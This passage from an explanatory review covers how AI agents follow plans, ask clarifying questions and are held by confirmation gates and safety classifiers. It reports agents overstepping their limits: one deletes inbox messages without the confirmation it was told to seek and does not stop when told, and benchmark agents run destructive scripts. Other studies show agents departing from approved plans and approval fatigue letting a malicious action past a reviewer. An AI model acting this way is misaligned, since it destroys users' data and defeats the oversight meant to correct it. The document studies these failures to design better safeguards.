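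One likely reason agents depart from a plan is that nothing forces them to follow it. As the run goes on, the model's context fills with file contents, error messages and its own earlier reasoning, and the plan may lose influence. In tests by Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations and helped the agents fix more bugs.

### Enforcing the plan, and leaving it for good reason

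A stronger remedy is to take control of the order away from the model. A separate program, or executor, holds the plan and gives the model one part of it at a time. Oota and colleagues built four of these:

- The predefined executor works through a complete plan without changing it.
- The sequential executor runs one step, looks at the result and revises the remaining steps if necessary.
- The hierarchical executor divides the task into subgoals, hands each to a worker and combines their results.
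- The search executor writes several plans, carries out each one separately and keeps the best run.

With DeepSeek on the household tasks, success rose from 48% when the plan was only in the prompt to 92% with the search executor. On the software bugs, it rose from 36% to 44% with the hierarchical executor. Part of the search executor's lead comes from getting several attempts. It would also be hard to use on real files, because the agent would need to work on copies to try different ways of deleting a folder and keep the best result.

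The predefined executor comes closest to what a user probably expects after pressing "Accept Plan", but it did much worse. With DeepSeek, it reached 56% on the household tasks and 37% on the software bugs, only slightly more than leaving the plan in the prompt. On WebArena it reached 37%, compared with 47% for leaving the plan in the prompt. It kept the steps in order but didn't always finish them within the number of actions allowed, and it couldn't respond to surprises. Most of the large gains therefore came from executors that could do more than follow one fixed list.

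This supports the objection that an agent is sometimes right to depart from its plan. If the file agent finds a colleague editing a file it is about to move, following the plan would interrupt the colleague's work. Some departures in the coding study also looked like adjustments to circumstances. GPT-5 mini seemed to vary its approach with the difficulty of the bug, and on a harder set of bugs, agents soon gave up on writing new tests and used the project's existing ones.

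Even so, agents that followed the standard plan generally fixed more bugs. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues also found that a poor plan was worse than no plan, and that adding sensible-looking phases near the start could make results worse. If a user makes bad edits to a plan, an agent that follows the plan will carry out those edits too.

Plan quality was also a poor guide to success in Oota and colleagues' experiments. A language model scored the plans for the household tasks, and its scores barely correlated with whether the agent succeeded (no correlation was stronger than 0.18). With DeepSeek, the sequential executor's plans scored higher than the search executor's, but the sequential executor succeeded in 64% of tasks and the search executor in 91%.

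A reasonable compromise would be to let the agent change how it works but not what the user approved. Sorting the files before or after listing them makes no difference to the user, so the agent could decide that alone. Before changing which files it will move, where they will go or whether it will delete them, it should show the new plan and wait for approval. Magentic-UI requires approval for any new plan, but three participants found it excessive to approve a change they had just requested. The agent could skip the second approval when it makes exactly the change the user asked for.

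### How developers supervise agents before they run

Approving a plan is quick, but developers who use coding agents do a good deal of other supervision beforehand. Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four forms of oversight from interviews in July and August 2025. Two happen before the agent starts: setting limits and standing instructions, and planning the task with the agent. The other two are watching the run and reviewing the result.

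The developers set limits in different ways. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another maintained a file of basic instructions for each project and called it the most important asset. Others left the default settings alone. It is unclear how much such files achieve. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compared 2,053 written instructions in public software projects with the changes that three widely used coding agents made. Average compliance was 59.8%, and most instructions were either always followed or never followed. These were standing instructions, not approved plans, but developers also rely on them before a run.

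Planning took more effort. Developers broke a task into small pieces that they could test separately, so that the agent had fewer decisions to make and changed fewer files. One had learned not to leave an agent alone with a large project, because it would make an important technical decision in one part and, hours later, a different one in another. This developer now settled the product requirements, then the technical specification, then the interface, before having the agent produce an implementation plan and a task list.

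The developers rarely watched agents work. Most never looked at an agent's reasoning unprompted, and those who did only skimmed it. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that planning made this possible, because small, well-defined tasks finish quickly and are easier to check afterwards. The developers still discussed reviewing the finished code more than any other form of oversight, so planning did not replace it.

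Several developers also judged the finished work by the plan, assuming the agent had followed it. One, who didn't care what the agent did in between, said "I just look at the plan". This is risky given the rates that Oota and colleagues measured, especially with long plans. Breaking the work into tasks of two or three steps is safer than approving twelve steps at once.

We can't tell from these 17 developers how common these habits are. Twelve worked at Microsoft, like the researchers, and all had experience with agents. The researchers asked about the time before, during and after a run, which partly shaped the four categories. People without programming experience may do much less before a run, since they have no specifications to write and may not know what an agent is likely to get wrong.

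### What a plan leaves out

The two-step plan for the project files doesn't name any files, because the agent can't list them until it has run the search in the first step. The user is therefore approving a rule without seeing which files it will select. Dates can be misleading. For instance, if a backup program opened every file in March, none of them would count as old.

One solution is for the agent to search the folder first without changing anything, which needs little or no approval. It then shows a plan for the changes, with the number of files, a list the user can open, and any files shared with other people. He and colleagues similarly suggest that the interface show the agent's expected action beside each step of the plan. In the currency task, this would have exposed the flaw, because the user would have seen a single transaction beside a step that mentioned two.

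Plans also leave out assumptions, often because they seem too obvious to state. In the Magentic-UI study, the agent assumed when comparing aquarium prices that the user did not live in Washington State, which was wrong for at least one participant. A plan step such as "Find the ticket prices" would not have revealed that assumption. One of the developers gave a programming example in which someone asks for a route from X to Y with a break at T. The agent may write a program that always stops at T, when the person wanted the length of the break to be a setting. The plan would be the same for either program.

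An agent's assumptions can come from material the user doesn't know it has read. During a week-long trial of Cocoa with seven researchers, one couldn't tell whether the agent was using their other plans when it drafted a new one. It was, but the interface didn't show this. A file agent might likewise decide which files count as "old" from an instruction the user gave months ago for a different folder. The preview should show both the choice and its source.

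A plan leaves out side effects because it lists only the agent's own actions. A user who reads "Move those files" won't learn that a weekly report takes its figures from one of them and will be blank on Monday. A trial run can reveal some of these effects. He and colleagues suggest letting the agent simulate the whole task before the user decides where to step in, and one participant in their experiment wanted to plan, test, observe and then return to planning. For the project files, the agent could move copies in a test folder and check whether the report still works. It can check the report only if it knows the report exists, so the preview should also list which programs and shared folders the agent tested.

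## Expressing uncertainty and asking what the user meant

A plan preview looks equally tidy whether the agent is sure of the request or guessing. For example, a two-step plan for archiving old project files doesn't show that the agent thinks there is a fair chance the user wants them deleted instead.

A robot arm that slows down halfway between two objects looks hesitant, and a person watching may point to the right one. Pauses don't work this way in software, because users can't tell an uncertain agent from a slow website. A software agent has to say that it is unsure or choose an action that suits either interpretation of the request. If it can't tell whether to archive files or delete them, it could ask, offer a plan for each, or move the files to a folder called "To delete" and explain that they are all still there.

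Like a stated intention, a question can also alert the user to a reading they hadn't considered.

### Three things an agent can be unsure about

| Uncertainty about | In the file example | A useful message |
|---|---|---|
| What the user wants | Archive or delete? | "Should I archive these files or delete them?" |
| The facts | Does anyone still use them? | "I found no links to these files on this drive. I couldn't check other drives." |
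| The agent's own ability | Can it repair the broken links? | "I may get the links in the spreadsheets wrong, so please check those." |

Only the user can settle doubt about what they want. An agent can often settle a question of fact by looking, and should do this before asking anyone. *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (2026) describes a robot that handles unclear requests this way. A language model generates hypotheses about which objects matter to the task, and the robot tests them by moving around and by inspecting and handling objects. If the agent may not be able to do a step, asking about the user's wishes won't help. It should warn the user, or it could pass the step to a person or a stronger model.

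A single confidence score doesn't show whether an agent is unsure which action to take or unsure what the user wants. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, gives the example of a shopping agent asked to "find me a shirt". The agent might report low confidence because many shirts look alike, in which case it should choose carefully, or because the user gave no colour or size, in which case it should ask. Matsnev therefore had agents give one score for how sure they were of the next action and another for how incomplete the request was.

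### KnowNo: a robot that asks when several options remain

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, gave robots with language-model planners a statistical rule for when to ask. They called the method KnowNo, for "know when you don't know". In their example, a user tells a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The robot then goes through four steps:

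1. The language model writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D, such as "put the plastic bowl in the microwave". The program adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers this multiple-choice question, and the program reads off the probability that the model gives to each letter. Comparing letters avoids a bias that comes from comparing sentences of different lengths.
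3. The program keeps every option whose probability reaches a cut-off.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person for help, usually by offering the remaining options.

The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of answers with a chosen error rate. The method needs example situations in which someone has marked the right option. For N examples and an error rate of ε, the program sets the cut-off so that the right option's score reaches it in at least (N + 1)(1 − ε) of the examples, rounded up. With 400 examples and an ε of 0.15, that is 341 examples.

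Suppose this gives a cut-off of 0.2, and the model assigns 0.5 to the plastic bowl, 0.3 to the metal bowl and less than 0.1 to each of the others. Both bowls stay in the set, so the robot asks which one the user means.

The guarantee is

P(right option is in the set) ≥ 1 − ε

The guarantee holds because a new situation from the same source is equally likely to take any place in a ranking with the 400 examples. The chance that its right option reaches the cut-off is therefore at least 341 in 401, or just over 85%. If the person always picks the right option when it is there, the robot succeeds at least that often. Ren and colleagues used a slightly stricter cut-off to reuse one collection of examples for many new situations. For tasks with several steps, they scored each example by the step where the model gave the right option its lowest probability, so that the guarantee would cover the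 whole task.

KnowNo can meet its target success rate even when the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but it asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues tried GPT-3.5, it was biased towards the answer options labelled D and E, whatever they stood for. KnowNo still reached its 85% target on kitchen tasks, but it asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% when it used Google's PaLM 2.

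Agents can ask a great many questions, though. In one experiment, a real robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, with only partial information about them. The robot completed 74% of tasks with help, close to the 75% target, and 38% without. But it asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of tasks. A simpler rule with the same planning success asked at 72% of steps and in every task. The researchers had made these tasks ambiguous on purpose, so an office agent would have less to ask about.

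Ren and colleagues state several assumptions, and software strains each of them:

- New situations must come from the same source as the examples. A user who changes jobs will start making different requests.
- The person must answer correctly. A busy user may click the first option.
- The text given to the model must describe everything relevant. A file agent may not know that a colleague depends on a folder.
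- The robot must be able to carry out the chosen action. A command can fail halfway.

KnowNo also needs the model's probabilities, and Matsnev notes that most commercial model services don't provide them. The guarantee limits how often the robot fails, regardless of the damage, so putting a metal bowl in the microwave counts the same as putting a doughnut in the wrong place.

Later robot research has given more weight to the burden of answering questions. *PACT* (2026) trains a model to choose between asking and acting, based on what it knows about the person, their past interactions and how many more questions it may ask that day. Other researchers have replaced the fixed failure rate with a comparison of the drawbacks of asking and acting.

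### When a question is worth asking

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the agent has misread "clear out the old project files". If it deletes files that the user wanted to keep, repairing the damage will take 60 minutes. The expected loss from acting without asking is 0.2 × 60 = 12 minutes, so a question that takes the user one minute to answer is well worth asking.

If the agent would move the files to another folder, the user can undo a mistake in two minutes. The expected loss is then 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 minutes, which is less than the question would take, so the agent should proceed and say how it understood the request.

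In general, a question pays if

chance of misreading × time to repair the mistake > time the question takes

The agent should therefore ask about the deletion if the chance of a misreading is above 1/60, or about 1.7%. It should ask about the move only if the chance is above 50%, so the same doubt about a sentence can justify a question about the deletion but not about the move.

Decision theorists call the expected improvement from an answer its value of information. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) traces the idea in interface design to principles by Eric Horvitz, which include using dialogue to resolve key uncertainties while considering its drawbacks. The 12-minute saving depends on the answer removing all risk of a misreading. If the question is confusing and the answer only halves the risk, the saving falls to six minutes.

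*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies this comparison to agents that take requests in ordinary language. The agent estimates how much an answer would improve the outcome of its action, and asks only if that improvement exceeds a penalty for asking. This method completed more tasks with fewer questions than several alternatives, including one that chose the question expected to remove the most uncertainty (the highest expected information gain).

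The file example shows why removing the most uncertainty is a poor goal when choosing a question. If the user is equally likely to prefer the folder name "Archive" or "Old files", asking about the name resolves one bit of uncertainty. Asking whether to archive or delete resolves only 0.72 bits when the chances are 80% and 20%. An agent that maximises information gain would therefore ask about the name, even though a wrong name takes a few seconds to fix and a wrong deletion takes an hour.

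Researchers can also test which missing details matter. *LHAW* (2026) describes a method that removes a detail from a task and runs agents on the incomplete task. The detail is critical if the agents consistently fail without it. If they usually work it out themselves, it is harmless to omit, and asking about it would waste the user's time.

When an agent proceeds without asking, it should state the assumption it made. The prompts in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) contrast asking with stating an assumption. If a user asks who currently chairs the African Union Commission, a model can ask which year the user means, or it can give a name and the date of its information. A file agent might write, "I took 'clear out' to mean that you want to keep these files, so I moved them to Archive." Undoing the move might take about two minutes if the user reads that sentence soon, but it could take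 much longer after a month of new files and links.

### What a question costs the user

The minute in the calculation covers only reading the question and typing a reply. If the question interrupts difficult work and the user needs ten minutes to get back into it, the total is 11 minutes, and the threshold for asking about the deletion rises from 1.7% to about 18%. If the user is at lunch, the agent may wait an hour for a reply.

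*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers a person who supervises several tasks at once. Each question uses attention that another task might need more, so the agent has reason to search for the missing information first. But searching takes time that the agent could spend on other work, and each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed. The agent can also keep working while it waits for an answer. For example, a file agent that has asked about signed contracts can archive everything else.

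The agent should usually ask about deletion before the user turns to something else. Some questions can't come that early, because the agent finds the signed contracts only after opening the folder. It could finish all its reading first, then ask everything in one message before changing anything.

Users complain about interruptions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*, studied 221 Reddit posts about problems with agents and interviewed 14 agent users. The problems they list include excessive confirmations, which disrupt people's work, misread instructions and mistaken purchases. They selected posts about problems, so the study can't show how common these problems are.

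### How often agents ask when they should

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a language model shorten 500 reports of real software bugs until important details were missing. Coding agents received either the full report or the short one, and could question a simulated user, another language model that had the full report.

The agents almost never asked questions unless the prompt mentioned them. The table shows how often each agent failed to ask about a short report ("missed") and how often it asked about a full one ("needless"). The mild prompt said the agent could ask if anything was unclear, and the strong prompt said asking was critical to success.

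| Model | Missed, mild prompt | Needless, mild prompt | Missed, strong prompt | Needless, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 made fewer errors of both kinds with the strong prompt. Llama asked about nearly everything, and Qwen never asked. The study counted only questions in the first three turns, so it would have missed any later ones.

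In a separate test, agents that were required to ask a simulated user questions solved up to 74% more of the short reports than when they couldn't ask. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4's success rate on short reports reached 89% of its rate on full reports. Real users would probably be less patient and less well informed than the simulated one.

*Ask or Assume?* (2026) uses one agent to spot missing information and another to write the code. On a similar set of shortened bug reports, this setup with Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 69.4% of tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. The setup also asked fewer questions on simple tasks than on complex ones.

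*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on another benchmark, where it did less well. The benchmark consists of programming tasks that come with lists of the questions an agent should ask. Across four models, the two-agent method produced 24% of the necessary questions, and only a third of its questions were necessary. GPT-5.5 with an ordinary prompt asked 15% of the necessary questions, although 59% of its questions were necessary. All the models ran at a low reasoning setting, which may have hurt their results.

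Fang and colleagues' method, CONTRA, checks whether the answer to a question would change what the program does. It first lists many possible questions and drops those that are irrelevant or that the request already answers. For each remaining question, it writes two plausible answers, generates three programs for each answer, and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if at least two of the three programs in each group agree and the two groups produce different results. With GPT-5.5, CONTRA raised the share of necessary questions that were asked to 37%, and half of the questions it asked were necessary. A file agent could do something similar by carrying out both readings of a request on copies of the folder and comparing the results. This would take more computation than asking the user, but none of the user's time.

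*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.3. It used seven versions of each of 48 tasks, one complete and six with an unclear or missing goal, context or constraint. Each model ran in four harnesses, the programs that manage an agent's loop and tools. Agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of the incomplete tasks in one harness, NullClaw, and in 8.5–10.7% in the other three. The harness affected how often agents asked more than the model did, so developers can change this rate without waiting for a better model.

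Agents could sometimes find missing information themselves, so not every gap needed a question. But when the goal was missing, they succeeded in only 12.5% of runs. Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to those questions would have raised success to 36.6%.

Missing constraints are a harder problem. Agents finished 77.5% of these tasks, about the same share as with complete instructions, but broke the unstated rule in every task they finished. Agents rarely ask about such rules because they can finish the work without knowing them. If the user forgets to mention signed contracts, for example, the agent can archive all two hundred files without getting stuck. Answers to the questions agents did ask would have raised success on these tasks only from zero to an estimated 3.2%.

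### Agents that press on regardless

Agents that work on a desktop also tend to guess. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2026) introduces BLIND-ACT, a benchmark of 90 tasks divided equally into those that are harmful only in context, those that are ambiguous, and those that are contradictory or impossible. In one ambiguous task, the user says that a script in the current folder tidies up files and asks the agent to run it, but the folder contains two scripts. Agents often chose one by its name without opening it, and that script deleted all the files.

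Across nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, agents showed an intention to pursue the goal regardless of feasibility, safety or context in 80.8% of tasks on average, and fully carried it out in 41.3%. For the ambiguous tasks alone, the figures were 74.0% and 42.6%. Prompting agents to consider safety, feasibility and context lowered the overall average rate of showing this intention to 65.2%, and prompting them to pause and reflect before acting lowered it to 61.4%.

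Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks in trial runs until they reliably provoked this behaviour, so the 80.8% rate doesn't apply to ordinary office tasks. The benchmark also doesn't measure whether agents ask questions. For example, an agent could have opened both scripts and run the harmless one without help from the user.

None of these experiments covers the strongest models available in late 2026, but AM-Bench results suggest that more capable models won't necessarily ask more clarifying questions. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two best models when instructions were complete, but came fourth of five when they weren't.

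### Questions that users can answer

Agents that ask questions don't always ask useful ones. In Ambig-SWE, Llama asked the simulated user about 2.6 questions per task, but they were often too general to produce useful answers, such as whether any workarounds existed. DeepSeek asked about details of the code that a user often wouldn't know. Claude Sonnet 4 read the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. It got almost as much information from about four questions as Qwen got from six.

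*ClarEval* (2026) gives an example similar to "clear out", in which a user asks a coding agent to "organize" a list. GPT-5 asked whether this meant sorting and, if so, in which order. A weaker model first asked about side issues, such as the structure of the items, and took three turns to get to the sorting order. Another sorted the list by ID number without asking anything.

Training may help models choose better questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) argues that models ask safe, generic questions unless training rewards them for reducing uncertainty. *Asking What Matters* (2026) first measures which kinds of missing information affect success on software tasks, then uses the results to train the model. This method better reflects how useful an answer would be than a reward for reducing any kind of uncertainty.

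If the agent asks "Can you give me more details?" about the project files, the user may have to guess what is unclear. "Should I archive these 200 files or delete them permanently?" is quick to answer and shows the user which interpretation would do damage. The question should also allow another answer, as KnowNo does with its fifth option, because the user may want neither.

### Whether an agent's confidence can trigger a question

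To apply the rule for asking, the agent must estimate the chance that it has misread the request. If the true chance is 20% but the agent estimates 1%, it will calculate an expected loss of 0.6 minutes and delete the files without asking.

An agent's confidence is well calibrated if, when it reports 80% confidence, it succeeds about 80% of the time. Matsnev measured GPT-5.1's confidence in its actions on five sets of tasks, with three ways of asking for a confidence score. In every combination, the agent's confidence was higher than its success rate, by an average of 24 to 66 percentage points. These scores did not cover the agent's confidence in its reading of the request, but they give little reason to expect that confidence to be well calibrated either.

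Matsnev then tested whether the separate score for the request could prompt an agent to ask questions. A score of 0 meant the request was complete, 0.5 meant at least one detail was left open, and 1 meant critical details were missing. Agents had to ask a question when the score was 0.5 or higher. Matsnev removed details from half the tasks to see whether the agents would notice.

Results varied a lot between models and tasks. On household tasks, GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on 48% of the incomplete requests, and 94% of the requests it asked about were incomplete. On shopping tasks, those figures fell to 11% and 27%. An agent that asked at random would have scored about 50% on the second measure. Perhaps even the full shopping requests left something unclear. GLM-4.7 did much better on the same shopping tasks, scoring 83% and 69% on the two measures.

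The separate score still worked better than a single confidence score for nearly every model, but the extra reporting may have distracted the agents. Average task success fell from 28.6% with a simple confidence score to 27.0% with both scores and a record of earlier ones. Matsnev found that some agents spent most of their reasoning debating whether the request was complete and gave little thought to the action. Each agent attempted each task only once, so the average drop is small enough that it could be chance, but the drop was larger on some demanding web tasks.

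Another approach uses a model's internal activity instead of its stated confidence. *LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) recorded this activity in small models during tasks that went well and tasks that went badly. When a model's activity on a new task looked more like the failures, the program handed the task to a stronger model, Claude Opus 5. This solved 6.6–11.9 percentage points more tasks than handing over the same number at random. The method needs access to the model's internal activity, which rules out most commercial models. It also detects likely failure from any cause, so it is more useful for doubts about the model's ability than for doubts about what the user meant.

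Conformal prediction is a partial remedy because it sets its cut-off from results, so the scores themselves don't have to be accurate. A developer could apply it to an agent's own estimate of how incomplete a request is. But if that estimate carries little information, as with GPT-5.1 on the shopping tasks, the agent would have to ask nearly every time to reach a high success rate.

Software can often determine how hard a mistake would be to undo more reliably than the agent can judge whether it has understood the user. It can check whether a command moves files to the bin or deletes them permanently, and whether a recent backup exists. When a mistake would take an hour to repair, asking a one-minute question saves time on average unless the chance of a misreading is below 1.7%, and no agent in these experiments could estimate its own errors that precisely. Developers therefore have good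 reason to make the agent ask permission before steps that are hard to undo, however confident it is.

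## Asking for approval before steps that cannot be undone

A confirmation gate is a point where the agent must stop until the user approves a specific action. For the old project files, the gate would come just before permanent deletion, regardless of how clear the request is.

### How a gate works

For the deletion, a gate would go through these steps:

1. The agent proposes a command that deletes 200 files.
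2. A separate program classifies the command. It would let the agent list a folder without asking, but permanent deletion triggers the gate.
3. The program holds the command and shows the user what will change: "Permanently delete 200 files from Projects. 30 are shared with colleagues. No backup found."
4. The user approves the command, edits it or rejects it.
5. The program records the decision together with the exact command, then runs that command and nothing else.

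The separate program matters because an agent can ignore an instruction to ask first. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without showing her a list to approve or reject, and it did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction to confirm was only text for the model to read, and nothing outside the model enforced it.

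The summary in step 3 should come from the command, because the agent's own description may be wrong. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people use three existing agents. The most common agent error was a mismatch between the listed action and the real one. In one case, the list showed a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July selected.

### Deciding that a step is irreversible

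The type of action is a poor guide to whether the user can undo it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a single click can be high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation. A shell command usually has more direct power over files, but it is often easier to check because its effect can be read from its text. The program can't classify a click without information about what the button does.

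Yan built a program that uses a language model to label an agent's tools by consequence, such as spending, sending or deleting. The model reads each tool's name, description and list of inputs, and when it is unsure, the program asks the user. Yan tested the model on 100 tools that had not been used to refine its instructions, and deliberately included ambiguous ones. The model's main label matched the human judges' for 90% of the tools, and its full set of labels matched for 69%.

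This method classifies what a tool can do in general, without looking at a particular use of it. A tool that edits spreadsheets might correct one figure or blank every cell. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier for the company's coding agent that looks at each action instead. It works in three tiers:

- Actions that only read or search go ahead without a check.
- Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because version control (software that keeps earlier versions of files) lets the user review them.
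- A second model judges everything else, including shell commands and changes outside the project. It has more than twenty rules about what to block, and one group covers irreversible loss, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk.

The second model, a classifier, sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving an action. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent finds branches on the shared server and issues a command to delete them. The classifier should block this command because the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

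The classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent went further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, it might have treated a general request to tidy something as permission to overwrite its history. Software can therefore be fairly good at detecting destructive commands but bad at judging consent, which is a reason to ask the user.

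Whether someone can undo an action also depends on the state of the files. One command in the version-control program Git discards all changes the user has not yet saved to the project's history. The command does no harm if there are no such changes, and Anthropic's classifier now checks for them first.

People disagree about which actions are risky, so developers may do better to ask whether someone can reverse an action. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), a language model played three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and labelled 125 actions by a coding agent. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 safe, and the cautious one 45. Real colleagues might well differ in the same way over whether installing a program is risky, but they would probably agree more often about whether they could uninstall it.

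### Drafts, dry runs and delays

An agent can often avoid the irreversible step or put it off, and the user then has something concrete to check:

- With a draft, the agent prepares an email or a payment and the user sends it. Someone who trusts the agent may press "Send" without reading, so a draft gives no more protection than a gate if nobody looks at it.
- In a dry run, a command reports what it would do without doing it, for example by listing the 200 files it would delete. The list can go out of date if a colleague saves a new file in the folder before the real run. The real command should therefore act only on the files in the list.
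- With a delay, the software accepts the action but holds it for a while. The agent could move the files to a bin that empties after 30 days. This helps only if the user notices the mistake within that time, and it doesn't suit a payment that is due today.

Moving the project files to the bin is probably the best choice. The user can then reverse a decision that would otherwise need close attention, and the agent can carry on working.

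### What developers' products do

The Singapore Consensus on AI safety (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) summarises the several levels of approval that OpenAI documented for Operator, an early browser agent. Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences. On sensitive sites such as email, it used a "watch mode" that required the user's active supervision. It declined some high-risk tasks altogether.

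ChatGPT agent, a later product that included Operator's abilities, kept a similar scheme. OpenAI listed confirmations for high-impact actions, refusals and a watch mode on certain sites among its safeguards. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry lists paying for the items in a shopping cart as a step that needed the user's input. The entry also notes that the agent could in some cases go ahead when it asked for feedback and got none, whereas an approval gate would have made it wait.

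According to Spur, a company that sells customer-service software, OpenAI has replaced ChatGPT agent with ChatGPT Work, which launched on 9 July 2026. OpenAI's current product may therefore not include watch mode. OpenAI has also worked on making the model itself more careful, and found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions, in realistic tests of browsing and office work.

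Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on individual and team plans would leave approval of these actions to the classifier. In late October, Anthropic said it would extend this to most of its Claude apps the following week. Organisations on its enterprise plan were to get notice before their default changed.

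When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval. The classifier never approves some actions, such as sending the user's code or passwords to an outside service. The user can run these only by leaving auto mode or typing the command themselves. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

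Bengio and colleagues describe two tiers of approval in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents. For simple cases, the user approves or rejects the proposed action. When a person needs to change the details or add information, the agent returns control before the action runs. The second tier would let the user remove ten of the project files from the list instead of rejecting the whole deletion.

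Singapore's government framework for AI agents, which Bengio and colleagues summarise, similarly recommends human approval for high-stakes decisions and irreversible actions, when the agent behaves unusually, and at limits the user has set.

### When to check during a long task

Checks also help with mistakes that users can undo, because later steps may build on an early error. Zhou and colleagues worked out how often an agent should stop for a check if the aim is to save the user's time. In their study of eight people, they saw the same pattern again and again:

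1. Confirm: the user compares the result with what they expected.
2. Diagnose: if it looks wrong, the user goes through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake.
3. Correct: the user tells the agent how to fix it.
4. Redo: the agent repeats the work from that step onwards.

The study covered 40 runs. The user went on to diagnosis in 35 of them and made a correction in 33.

Each check takes time, but a late check means more steps to search and more work to redo. If step i was the last one the user verified and the next check comes after step j, the expected time is

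T(i, j) = confirm + P(no error) × rest from j + Σ P(first error at m) × (diagnose + correct + redo + rest from m − 1)

The sum runs over every step m where the first error could occur. "Rest" is the expected time to finish the remaining task with the best possible checks. The program starts at the end of the task and works backwards, finding the best next check from each step.

Suppose a task has two steps, a check takes 5 seconds, inspecting a step takes 5 and redoing a step takes 20. Correction time doesn't affect the choice of schedule, because the user has to correct every mistake either way.

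| Chance that each step is right | One check at the end | A check after each step |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14.4 seconds | 16.7 seconds |
| 70% | 40.8 seconds | 35.7 seconds |

A reliable agent should therefore work longer between checks. These times exclude the first attempt at the two steps, which takes the same time under both schedules.

Zhou and colleagues then tested the method with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Each task had 8 to 16 steps. With the model's checks, people needed an average of 229 seconds to get a correct result, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they needed when they checked only at the end. They checked more often, but each check took 38% less time because there was less to review. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, and seven preferred a single check at the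 end.

Almost all of the time saved came from runs with early mistakes. The checks cut the time taken by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and about 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it went wrong late. Every run contained a mistake, so the saving would be smaller with an agent that usually gets everything right. The experiment did not test checks after every step or at regular intervals.

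The model counts only time, assumes that the agent can redo any wrong step, and schedules checks after the agent has acted. A developer therefore can't use it to decide where to put a gate before a deletion, because a check is too late once the agent has permanently deleted the wrong files. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future work explore mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, regardless of the system's estimate of its own accuracy. A developer could use the model's schedule for the reversible steps and add a gate before each irreversible one.

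### How more requests can make an agent less safe

Approval gates are meant to catch mistakes. The main objection to putting one before every action is approval fatigue, in which people stop reading the requests after seeing many harmless ones.

Turan modelled this with a guard that gives each action a risk score and passes the riskier ones to a person. The person catches every dangerous action among the first C requests. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further request, until it reaches 20%:

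chance of catching it = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × requests beyond C)

If C is 25, the person catches 60% of dangerous actions by the 45th request and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan ran this model on the 125 coding actions and varied how many of them went to the person:

| Requests before fatigue (C) | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through when the guard asks about everything |
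|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When fewer actions require approval, some dangerous ones go through without a check, but the person is more alert when reviewing the rest. Up to a point, the benefit of that alertness outweighs the harm from the missed checks.

An attacker could use the same weakness. In Turan's simulation, a malicious action came after 50 harmless ones. When the guard requested approval for 88% of harmless actions, with C at 25, the tired reviewer approved the malicious action 40% of the time. When the guard requested approval for only 26% of harmless actions, the reviewer still caught the malicious one.

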